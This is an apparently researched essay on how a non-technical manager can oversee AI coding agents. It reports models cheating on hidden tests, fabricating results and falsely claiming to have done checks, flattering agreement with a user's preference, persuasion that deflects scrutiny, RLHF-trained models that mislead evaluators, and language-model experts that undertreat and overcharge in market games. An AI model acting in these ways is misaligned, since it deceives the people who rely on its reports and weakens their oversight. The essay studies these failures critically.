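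METR's tasks have hidden tests that a model can exploit, and METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Cheating may therefore be more common or less common in ordinary work than in METR's tests. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's own system card, as quoted by the trade publication R&D World, describes "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

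Anthropic's results suggest that developers can reduce false reports considerably. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's commentary on the system card for those models, gives a rate of 4.6 percent for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 ran the agent in the employee prediction task, so participants who trusted its account of the work were relying on a model that did poorly on this test.

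Even the lower rate would matter to a manager who reads many reports. If 4.6 percent of summaries in her work were dishonest too, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 20 was dishonest would be about 61 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because the test probably does not match her work closely.

Newer models still make some of these false claims. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists examples that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.8 (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*). The model falsely claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes and to have carried out a check.

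METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct and shared the incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. But if later models showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of false reports is therefore more convincing evidence of improvement when evaluators can compare the reports with independent records of what the agent did.

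### Agreement with what the manager already prefers

Suppose the manager writes, "I like design A because it meets our deadline. Is it a good choice?" The agent replies that A is excellent and praises its short delivery time. The manager may take this as a technical opinion, although the agent has only repeated her own reason for liking A.

Mittal and colleagues call this agreement bias: an agent defers to the user's preference despite evidence against it. In their survey, 15 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it, the highest share for any failure. It accounted for only 1.4 percent of the failures reported on Reddit, perhaps because people rarely post about an agent that agreed with them.

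An agent's approval is weak evidence that a choice is good if the agent also approves most bad choices. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 25 percent chance that A is the wrong design. If the agent endorses 95 percent of good choices and 90 percent of bad ones, its approval should lower the manager's estimate only to 24 percent. If it endorsed only 20 percent of bad choices, the same approval, in the same words, should lower the estimate to about 7 percent.

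*Honesty & Hallucinations*, another part of the notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 80.0 percent on honesty about false premises, up from 76.0 percent for the best earlier Claude model. For the portal, such a premise might be that the customers' data must be safe because everyone has to sign in. On a test of honesty under pressure, the model scored 95.4 percent, the same as the earlier best. Neither test involves a manager choosing a software design, but the results suggest that this problem has improved less than dishonest summaries of code.

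Agents should defer to the manager on some matters. She knows how much the deadline matters to the company, and if she still prefers option A after learning about its weaknesses, the agent has no reason to keep objecting. But the agent should not treat her preference as evidence about security or capacity.

### More persuasion in response to questions

Asking an agent to justify its work can lead to more persuasion instead of better evidence. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz and others in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and examined how the model responded when the consultants tried to check its work.

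The model usually defended its original recommendation when the consultants questioned it. It first added statistics and other supporting information. After more questions, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised greater effort and transparency, but did not change its conclusion. If the questions continued, it combined claims about its credibility with more logical arguments and attempts to build rapport.

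An agent can therefore seem to agree with a manager while keeping its original conclusion. In the study, GPT-4 told users "You are correct in your assessment" and described the work as a partnership. It also shifted blame, suggesting in one case that the consultant had not provided any financial data. The portal's manager could ask three times whether the design is secure and get a more reassuring answer each time, without the agent running any new tests.

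The study has limitations. Downes, a commentator on educational technology, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it did not, the model may sometimes have been defending a reasonable choice. Walsh also does not report how many consultants the model persuaded to change their minds. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) mentions 244 consultants, which may be the larger group that the 72 came from.

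A good engineer would also defend a sound design, so persistence alone doesn't show that the agent is wrong. The manager can look for evidence that could have gone against the agent's conclusion. For example, the manager learns something from trying to open another customer's booking, because the attempt might succeed, but not from reading another paragraph about how secure the design is. The researchers similarly advise people to check facts outside the conversation.

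### Whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing

The way developers train models may be one cause of misleading reports. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would rate highly. If raters miss errors, training may reward answers that only look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. For programming, they recruited ten students with experience in Python. In a pilot study, the students typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

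The students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. After the model's training, they approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The model had learned to write programs that passed simple tests, avoided the common errors people look for, and were harder to read. In the story task, the model often supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

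Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the experiment had cut most of the stories short. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the model received too little of the story to determine the correct answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, received none of the story, so it could reward a plausible argument without being able to check whether it was true.

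Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story task with a newer model and gave both the model and its judge the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the stories again with the same model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation, but the published paper did not mention it.

The programming result is still in dispute. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment had cut off roughly 30 percent of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with human reviewers. They accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading answers, and that training on user feedback has done so in real products.

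Like the judge without the story in the flawed original experiment, the manager can assess whether the agent's argument sounds plausible but not whether it is true. If companies train agents on the approval of managers like her, the agents may learn to write reassuring proposals. Training them on feedback from engineers who can check the design should reduce that risk.

### How much the agent should volunteer

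When the manager asks only about time and price, the agent can still add a sentence about what receptionists can read. That leaves every decision to her, and she may care about the information even though she didn't ask for it. Keeping to her criteria would be the simplest policy, and she has the authority to decide what matters. She may also have good reasons for asking only about time and price. The portal might be a prototype that the company will discard in a month, or she might already have arranged an expert review. Users also dislike agents that exceed their task, which accounted for 7.5 percent of the failures on Reddit, but those complaints concern agents that did unrequested work.

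The opposite policy is to refuse to build the portal until an expert has reviewed the design. This would protect customers from a manager who ignores warnings, but it would also stop a two-person business with no engineer from building a simple tool. If the worst plausible failure would cost $4,000, a $5,000 review would cost more than it could save. The agent also can't easily confirm that a review took place, so a manager in a hurry could falsely claim that it had.

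Refusal can be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides a person's choice for her own good. That objection is strong when she is risking only her own time or money, but weaker for the booking portal, because a leak would harm customers who had no part in the decision. The agent could reasonably build a prototype with invented customers after a brief warning, but insist on a check of the access rules before the portal holds real people's records.

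For most proposals, it seems better for the agent to volunteer the information the manager would want than to stay silent or refuse, provided it keeps the report short. Suppose the agent lists 40 risks, 3 of which would change the manager's decision. She can't tell which ones matter and has time to follow up on only 5. If she picks at random, she has about a 66 percent chance of missing all 3. If the agent lists only 8 risks, including those 3, the chance falls to about 2 percent. But an agent that chooses poorly could leave the most important risk off the shorter list.

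A manager who keeps getting long lists could also stop reading them, just as repeated permission requests lead to approval fatigue. Mittal and colleagues found that people rated unnecessary requests for permission as one of the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5. They considered failing to ask before a consequential step both serious and hard to notice. This favours warning too often over warning too rarely, but people were rating single examples, so their answers don't show how they would feel after the fiftieth warning in a week.

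The right amount of explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. Terfloth and colleagues cite research by Nückles and others in which tutors with accurate information about a learner's knowledge adjusted their explanations and communicated more effectively. An agent usually has to guess what its manager knows, and a manager who pastes in technical requirements can look like an engineer.

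Asking the manager how well she understands the design may not help much, because people tend to overrate their understanding of agents' work. She can more reliably say whether she has run a system like this before and who will review it. In many cases, the agent can also avoid guessing how much she understands by including the short explanation for every reader. An engineer can skip four plain paragraphs in a few seconds, but a manager who needed them may have no other way to learn that every receptionist can read every customer's record.

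## How delegation wears down competence over time

A well-written proposal can help the manager with one design. Over several projects she might learn enough about software to need less help, and until then she can ask the company's engineers. But people learn to judge designs largely by working on them, so the more of that work agents do, the less practice anyone gets.

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills decline, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. She also gets the hardest cases. An engineer who once designed ten booking systems a year might now design none and step in only for problems an agent can't solve, with less recent practice than when she handled the easy ones too.

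Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents have the same effect, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper draws on research into many kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how much competence people lose by approving software designs. The evidence is also much stronger for people learning a skill than for experts or whole firms.

### The manager who never learns the field

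Suppose the manager takes a short course and has to build a small booking form herself. When one test customer sees another's appointment, she has to work out why, and she will probably ask about access rules in every later project. If an agent builds the form and fixes the error before she notices it, she gets a working form but has no reason to ask about access rules next time.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps with the work. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

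The group with the assistant scored 50 percent on average and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is much of what a reviewer does. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which the researchers think is how they learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

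More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. Even experienced programmers can therefore learn less about a new tool when they use AI.

Scores varied widely among the people who had the assistant, depending on how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | Participants | Average time | Average quiz score |
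|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

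The twelve people who asked the assistant about concepts or for explanations averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. The groups are small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions. The portal's manager works most like the four people who had the assistant write everything.

Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less from agents than from a chat assistant, because they would spend less time working out what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. The researchers had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. Half of the students had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples of code,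 so they had to write or adapt the program themselves. The researchers did not mention that a test would follow.

Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own programs without access to the code.

| Question | Correct answers with the agent | Correct answers with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts does your program contain? | 70% | 79% |
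| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students with the agent could barely tell which of two pieces of code was their own, a test on which guessing would score 50 percent. They predicted the effects of a change about as well as the others, although the researchers suspect those questions were too easy.

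The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colour the symbols and build a reset button, this time with only the chatbot. The researchers estimate that the agent group gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. Including a small remaining difference, the group scored 4 points higher, which is well within the range of chance, so its earlier advantage had largely disappeared.

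The split into gains and losses comes from a statistical model, because researchers cannot randomly assign how well people understand something. The comparison group also had some AI help, so the experiment does not show what students would have learned on their own.

Students with the agent rated their understanding lower than the chatbot group did, and across both groups these ratings matched the test results fairly well. This is more encouraging than the earlier studies, in which people overestimated their understanding or involvement. But students still preferred the agent, even though they knew they understood less with it. One student rarely reviewed its changes despite expecting that habit to be "detrimental in the long run." Another, who had used the chatbot, questioned the point of learning everything "when the AI can build it out for you."

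Both experiments involved people who could already program. Shen and Tamkin also describe research by Wiles and others on consultants without technical training, who are more like the portal's manager. AI helped them do data science, but the improvement did not last after they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which strengthens a person only while she wears it. By analogy, the manager may approve her tenth design knowing little more about security than when she approved her first, although none of these studies followed managers for that long.

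### The engineers who get less practice

An engineer who reviews agents' designs still gets some practice, but reviewing may keep her skills up less well than building does.

In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on questions about their code, while those who let changes through without approving them averaged 62 percent. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored lower on average than the chatbot group, who had written or adapted the code themselves. Only seven students reviewed file by file, and they already knew more about web programming, so careful review may not explain all of their lead over the other students who used the agent.

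To find out whether experts lose a skill, researchers need to measure the same people before and after they start using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss in medicine. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

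The researchers looked only at those unassisted examinations. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. That is 6 fewer patients in every 100, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 11.

Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, so the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

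A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

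The timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people go back to working without AI. They mention an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, a habit that could plausibly reverse.

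The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse between the first and last phases, and three got better. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. All the inexperienced doctors had also gained nearly a year and a half of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss.

An engineer at a company that keeps using agents is in the same position as the Polish doctors. Even if a few months of unassisted work would restore her skill, her manager still gets a weaker review today. The loss could be greater for engineers, because an agent takes over much more of the work than the colonoscopy system does, and the doctor still carries out the whole examination. But spotting a growth in a moving image is a very different skill from assessing a database design over several days, so the medical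 results show that such a loss is possible but give little indication of how large it would be in software.

### The firm that stops training reviewers

A firm can keep its experienced engineers in practice and still run out of people who can review designs. Junior engineers traditionally learn by doing routine work, such as fixing small errors and writing simple pages. If agents do this work more cheaply, the firm has less reason to hire juniors, and fewer people become senior engineers.

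Suppose a firm has ten senior engineers who review designs. Each year one leaves, and a junior who has finished five years of training replaces them. When agents take over the routine work, the firm stops hiring juniors. Those already in training fill the gaps for five years, so the number of reviewers stays at ten and the decision looks harmless. Ten years after hiring stopped, five reviewers remain. If the firm starts hiring juniors again then, the first one will finish training just as the last of the five leaves.

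Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call this the "Missing Junior Loop" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which models what happens to the economy as AI systems become able to do most measurable work. In the model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because verification depends on people's time and on experience that takes years to build. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

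Suppose an agent's design costs $20,000 today and that cost halves every year, while an expert review stays at $5,000. The review's share of the total cost rises from 20 percent now to 67 percent after three years. The review still prevents as much damage as before, but it looks increasingly expensive next to the design. If the company uses the lower price to order eight times as many designs, the same engineers who used to review all of them can review only one in eight.

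Catalini and colleagues sort work by whether it is cheap to automate and whether people can afford to verify it. Agents can safely take over work that meets both conditions. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check is dangerous, and Catalini and colleagues call it the "Runaway Risk Zone." The portal's security and maintainability could fall into this zone.

Firms may knowingly release unchecked work of this kind. If the company skips the review, it keeps the $5,000, while its customers bear part of the damage when their records leak. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms to do this, because each can profit from it even if it leaves everyone worse off.

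They also expect experts to help make themselves unnecessary. A senior engineer who corrects an agent's designs creates examples that a developer can use to train the next agent. This becomes a problem if the next agent learns enough for the firm to let her go but still makes the rare mistakes that only she would have caught.

The model is theoretical, and its conclusions depend on how people acquire expertise. If routine work is the only way to become a good reviewer, automating that work prevents new reviewers from developing. Catalini and colleagues think that AI-generated practice cases could shorten the training. A junior might review 50 designs with known flaws in a month, more than she would see in a year of ordinary work. Verification might also become easier, for example through better automatic tests. Catalini and colleagues are sceptical about using AI to check AI, because both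 systems can miss the same errors.

It is hard to tell whether firms are already losing expertise in this way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage data from AI tools cover many people but do not show what they have learned. A company's records, for example, might show that its juniors completed twice as many tasks this year, but not whether any of them could have done the work without AI. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

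Finished work may not show this either. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with more background knowledge built better programs when they had only the chatbot. With the agent, the strongest and weakest students did about equally well, although the weaker ones understood their programs less. A firm that promotes juniors based on what they deliver with agents could end up with reviewers who don't understand the work well enough to check it.

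Telling people to practise without AI may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent did in the next pilot, even after clearer warnings. These participants were online workers paid for a single session, so trainees with a career to think about might be more disciplined.

Weaker reviewers could also affect the agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that tired or unpractised people approve work too easily, so training agents on their approvals could make misleading reports more common.

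### Reasons to expect a smaller loss

The learning experiments were short. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that the results may not predict long-term skill. An hour-long experiment cannot show whether a developer who works with Trio for a year will catch up as she meets the same concepts many times, or fall further behind because she asks the assistant each time.

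People sometimes learn well with AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors maintained their unassisted detection rates after AI arrived, and those who were already good at detection improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies. The researchers reviewed the past records of only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily have affected the result.

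People may also gain new skills as they lose old ones. After a few projects, the portal's manager might learn which kinds of request lead to incomplete designs and keep a list of questions from past failures. But some of these skills seem to depend on knowing the field. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who gave the agent instructions in technical terms averaged 74 percent on the questions about their code, compared with 65 percent for those who copied the task description. The two groups had similar background scores, but all the students knew some technical terms, while the manager knows few. Practice with agents may not substitute for that knowledge, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that it made no detectable difference to how many hidden defects people fixed.

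Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for users to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise while it works. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough, because agents change so quickly. A manager who has learned to spot one agent's typical omissions may find that its successor makes different ones, though it may also make fewer.

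### How far the comparison with compilers holds

Programmers have given up a skill before without much harm. Early programmers wrote machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Compilers are programs that translate code from a programming language into machine code. Once they were reliable, most programmers stopped reading machine code, and many today cannot read it. If agents become as reliable as compilers, the ability to read ordinary code might matter just as little.

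This comparison is partly right. People can safely lose a skill if a machine does the work reliably and somebody can detect its errors. They then have more time for other things, and a few specialists can keep the old skill for the cases that still need it. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less than designing the whole system.

But a compiler starts from a complete instruction. The rules of the programming language determine what each line of code means, and the machine code has to do the same thing. Suppose a programmer writes that customers may open only their own bookings. The compiler can rearrange the steps to run faster, but it must not drop that condition. If the programmer forgets the condition, a correct compiler will not add it, so the mistake is in the programmer's own code, where a colleague can find it.

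The portal's manager asks the agent for a page where customers can see their bookings. One agent might have the server check who owns each booking, while another might only hide other people's bookings on the page. Her request allows both designs because it doesn't say what should happen if someone bypasses the page. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents are useful partly because people don't have to specify everything, but that this flexibility also raises the risk that agents will take consequential actions nobody foresaw.

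A compiler's past record is also better evidence about its next result than an agent's is. Many programmers use the same compiler under the same rules, so when one finds an error, the compiler's developers can fix it for everyone. An agent interprets each request afresh, and Deng and colleagues found that the same request could produce a security flaw in one run but not in the next.

The comparison works best for parts of the job that somebody can fully specify and test. An engineer who forgets how to write a method that sorts bookings by start time loses little, because she can define the correct order exactly and check any result against it. A company could try to specify the whole portal this way, but writing that specification would take much of the same knowledge as reviewing the design. Better agents would make fewer careless mistakes in the code, but somebody would still have to notice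 which decisions the request leaves open.

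## Supervising human specialists and supervising agents compared

Managers approved work they could not judge long before AI agents existed. A hospital director buys scanners she cannot inspect, and a shop owner signs contracts that only her lawyer fully understands. If the booking portal's manager had hired a software firm, she would have been no better able to judge its proposal and might well have compared the same two numbers.

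But besides her own reading of the work, a manager who hires a specialist relies on what she can find out about the specialist and on rules that penalize whoever does bad work. How much supervision changes when an agent does the work instead depends on how well these two safeguards apply to agents.

### What a layperson can find out about an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who does not know a field can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

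A layperson often cannot follow an expert's argument, but she can notice whether one expert answers another's objections. Goldman cautioned that a quick, smooth answer may reflect style more than knowledge. Hesitation is still a useful clue with people, because an engineer who mostly designs web pages will probably slow down when asked about encryption. An agent writes about web pages and encryption with the same fluency. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, notes that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are factually wrong.

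Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reach their views independently. Suppose a manager thinks a design is equally likely to be secure or insecure, and that engineers approve 90 percent of secure designs and 30 percent of insecure ones. One engineer's approval raises the probability that the design is secure to 75 percent. If two more engineers approve it independently, the probability rises to 96 percent. If they just repeat the first engineer's verdict, it stays at 75 percent. Goldman made the same point using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says.

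Three copies of one model fall between these cases. Their answers vary by chance, so a second copy can catch a slip by the first, but they all had the same training and are likely to miss the same things. Different models can share errors too. In the FlowCheck tests, all three AI systems dropped the same limit from the workshop schedule. Tomašev and colleagues warn that delegating to too narrow a range of agents makes failures more likely to coincide.

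Credentials show that qualified people have judged an expert's knowledge. Benchmark scores do something similar for agents but cover less. An engineer who passes an exam in web security usually knows a lot that was not on the exam. A buyer who saw only how often GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* would not guess that most of that code was insecure. A score also applies to one version of a model and may not hold for the next. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents carry digitally signed credentials for specific skills, but they have not tested the idea.

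Agents compare well with human specialists on conflicts of interest. A software firm earns more from a bigger project, whereas an agent earns no fee for overselling. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, a legal and economic analysis, argues that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it because they lack the competence for an unfamiliar or complex task. If so, a manager who knows that the agent has nothing to gain still knows little about whether its design is sound. The company that sells the agent also has its own interests, and it decides what behaviour to reward in training.

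Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Someone who cannot check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Similarly, the manager could call three companies whose booking systems an engineer built five years ago and ask whether they have had leaks or breakdowns.

An agent can complete more projects in a month than an engineer does in a career, so its record could be much longer. But poor security and maintainability may take years to show, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Even if an agent doesn't choose its tasks, its average success rate can hide a weakness. An agent that succeeds at all of 950 simple tasks but only 30 of 50 that involve access rules has an overall success rate of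 98 percent, even though it fails 40 percent of the tasks involving access rules.

### Services that buyers cannot judge even afterwards

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Their examples include removing an appendix, since a patient who recovers still does not know whether the operation was necessary. A portal's security is similar, because a year without a known breach may mean that the design is secure, nobody has attacked it, or nobody noticed the attack.

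Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) combined earlier models of these markets in one framework. An expert who both diagnoses the customer's problem and supplies the remedy can cheat in several ways. A software firm could undertreat by leaving out access checks that the portal needs, overtreat by building for a million users when the company has 3,000 customers, or overcharge by billing for a security test it never ran.

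*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a version of this model in which a customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away gets 1.6.

Without any rules, a selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher of his two prices. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average. Prices are whole numbers, and a customer who expects the cheap treatment will pay at most 3. Competition brings the price down to 3, and everyone with a big problem pays for a treatment that does not work.

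The economic literature offers several remedies:

- **Liability** obliges the expert to solve the problem. In the model, competing experts then charge everyone 5, and customers gain 5 on average instead of 2.
- **Verifiability** lets the customer see which treatment she received, so the expert can charge only for that one. If he charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, he earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers again gain 5 on average.
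- **Reputation** makes cheating cost the expert future business.
- **Separating advice from sale** removes the reason to recommend too much. A doctor who earns nothing from the pharmacy has no financial reason to prescribe more pills. The separation has a cost, since a mechanic who has opened an engine to find a fault could often repair it on the spot.

In Erlei's version, experts always diagnose the problem correctly and at no cost, so they fail customers only on purpose. An agent may get the diagnosis wrong. Equal profits on both treatments do not help if the agent has overlooked the need for access checks. The manager may be able to verify that the agent built what it proposed, but not that the proposal was right. Liability deals with incompetence more directly, because it depends on the result, not the expert's intentions.

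The manager could still separate advice from sale by paying an independent engineer, rather than a second copy of the agent, to decide what the portal needs before the agent builds it.

### Experiments with language models as experts

To test whether these remedies work with AI experts, Erlei first ran the market with people as both experts and customers, about 300 in each role. He then replaced the human experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to maximise the earnings of the person it acted for. About 200 people were customers in each version of this experiment. Everyone played for real money under all three sets of rules.

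The table compares the human experts with the version of the model that received only instructions. Efficiency is total income as a share of the maximum possible.

| Measure | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, human experts | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Efficiency, language model | 37% | 39% | 84% |
| Customers' share of income, human experts | 70% | 73% | 66% |
| Customers' share of income, language model | 41% | 56% | 38% |

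Without rules, 66 percent of customers approached a human expert but only 44 percent approached the model. The model always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price, whereas only about 30 percent of the human experts planned to cheat any customer. Four customers facing the model earned 3.58 in total on average, but would have earned 6.4 by staying away. So unregulated markets for expertise are workable partly because many human experts are honest when they could profit from cheating.

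Liability removed the difference in efficiency, and 78 percent of customers took part with either kind of expert. But the model charged high prices, so customers kept a much smaller share of the income.

In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective, and most did. When customers could see the chosen objective, participation without rules rose from 66 to 80 percent and efficiency from 52 to 74 percent. Selfish models fell from 53 to 11 percent of choices, while models that maximised the joint earnings of expert and customer rose from 20 to 58 percent. A human expert cannot disclose an objective in this way, since nobody can inspect a lawyer's motives. But the disclosures in the experiment were always true, and the portal's manager could not easily confirm what a developer had trained its agent to pursue.

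Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the instruction to maximise earnings explains much of its behaviour. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.1 for both experts and customers. In single-round markets without rules, the expert agents planned to undertreat and overcharge every time, even when they had no stated objective. Nearly all customer agents stayed away unless the experts were told to maximise joint earnings, but all of them took part when the experts were liable.

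Erlei and Meub then ran markets for 16 rounds, with 15 simulations of each condition. In some conditions, customers could recognise an expert who had cheated them. This ability raised total income from $234 to $322 per market when experts had no stated objective. When experts were selfish, it cut customers' combined income from $160 to $55, about half of the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Customer agents kept returning to dishonest experts whose prices were low enough. A manager who asks one agent to choose another could therefore get a choice with the same bias towards price as her own.

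Verifiability also worked differently with AI agents than with people. In earlier human experiments by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, it raised efficiency from 13 to 34 percent in markets without reputation. In the comparable markets with GPT-5.1 and no stated objective, efficiency fell from 47 to 9 percent. These percentages count only income above what everyone would earn by not trading, which is a stricter measure than the one in the table.

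The experts' instructions had a much stronger effect on honesty. In the 16-round markets with neither reputation nor verifiability, experts with no stated objective undertreated almost every customer with a big problem. Experts told to maximise joint earnings undertreated these customers in 6 percent of cases, although they set prices so low that they lost money.

Neither paper shows that a coding agent would cheat the portal's manager. The models were playing a game in which cheating was profitable, while an agent that designs software has no profit margin to protect. The results suggest that remedies that work on people need to be tested again on agents, and that liability is the most dependable remedy in these markets. However, no court can enforce liability perfectly, as the simulations did.

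### Who answers for the damage

A structural engineer who approves an unsafe building can lose money, a licence and a career. Software engineers have less at stake in most countries, but they can still lose a job or a client. An agent has nothing of its own to lose, and Kolt points out that fines and prison do not deter a system that values neither money nor freedom. Developers could try to make agents care about their own money, but that would create the conflicts of interest that the law tries to prevent in people.

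Personal consequences also give specialists a reason to object. If the manager asked an engineer to drop the access checks to meet a deadline, the engineer might refuse to sign off on the result. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from research on organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. They worry that this range is too wide in current agents, which tend to comply unless a request clearly breaks a rule. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them.

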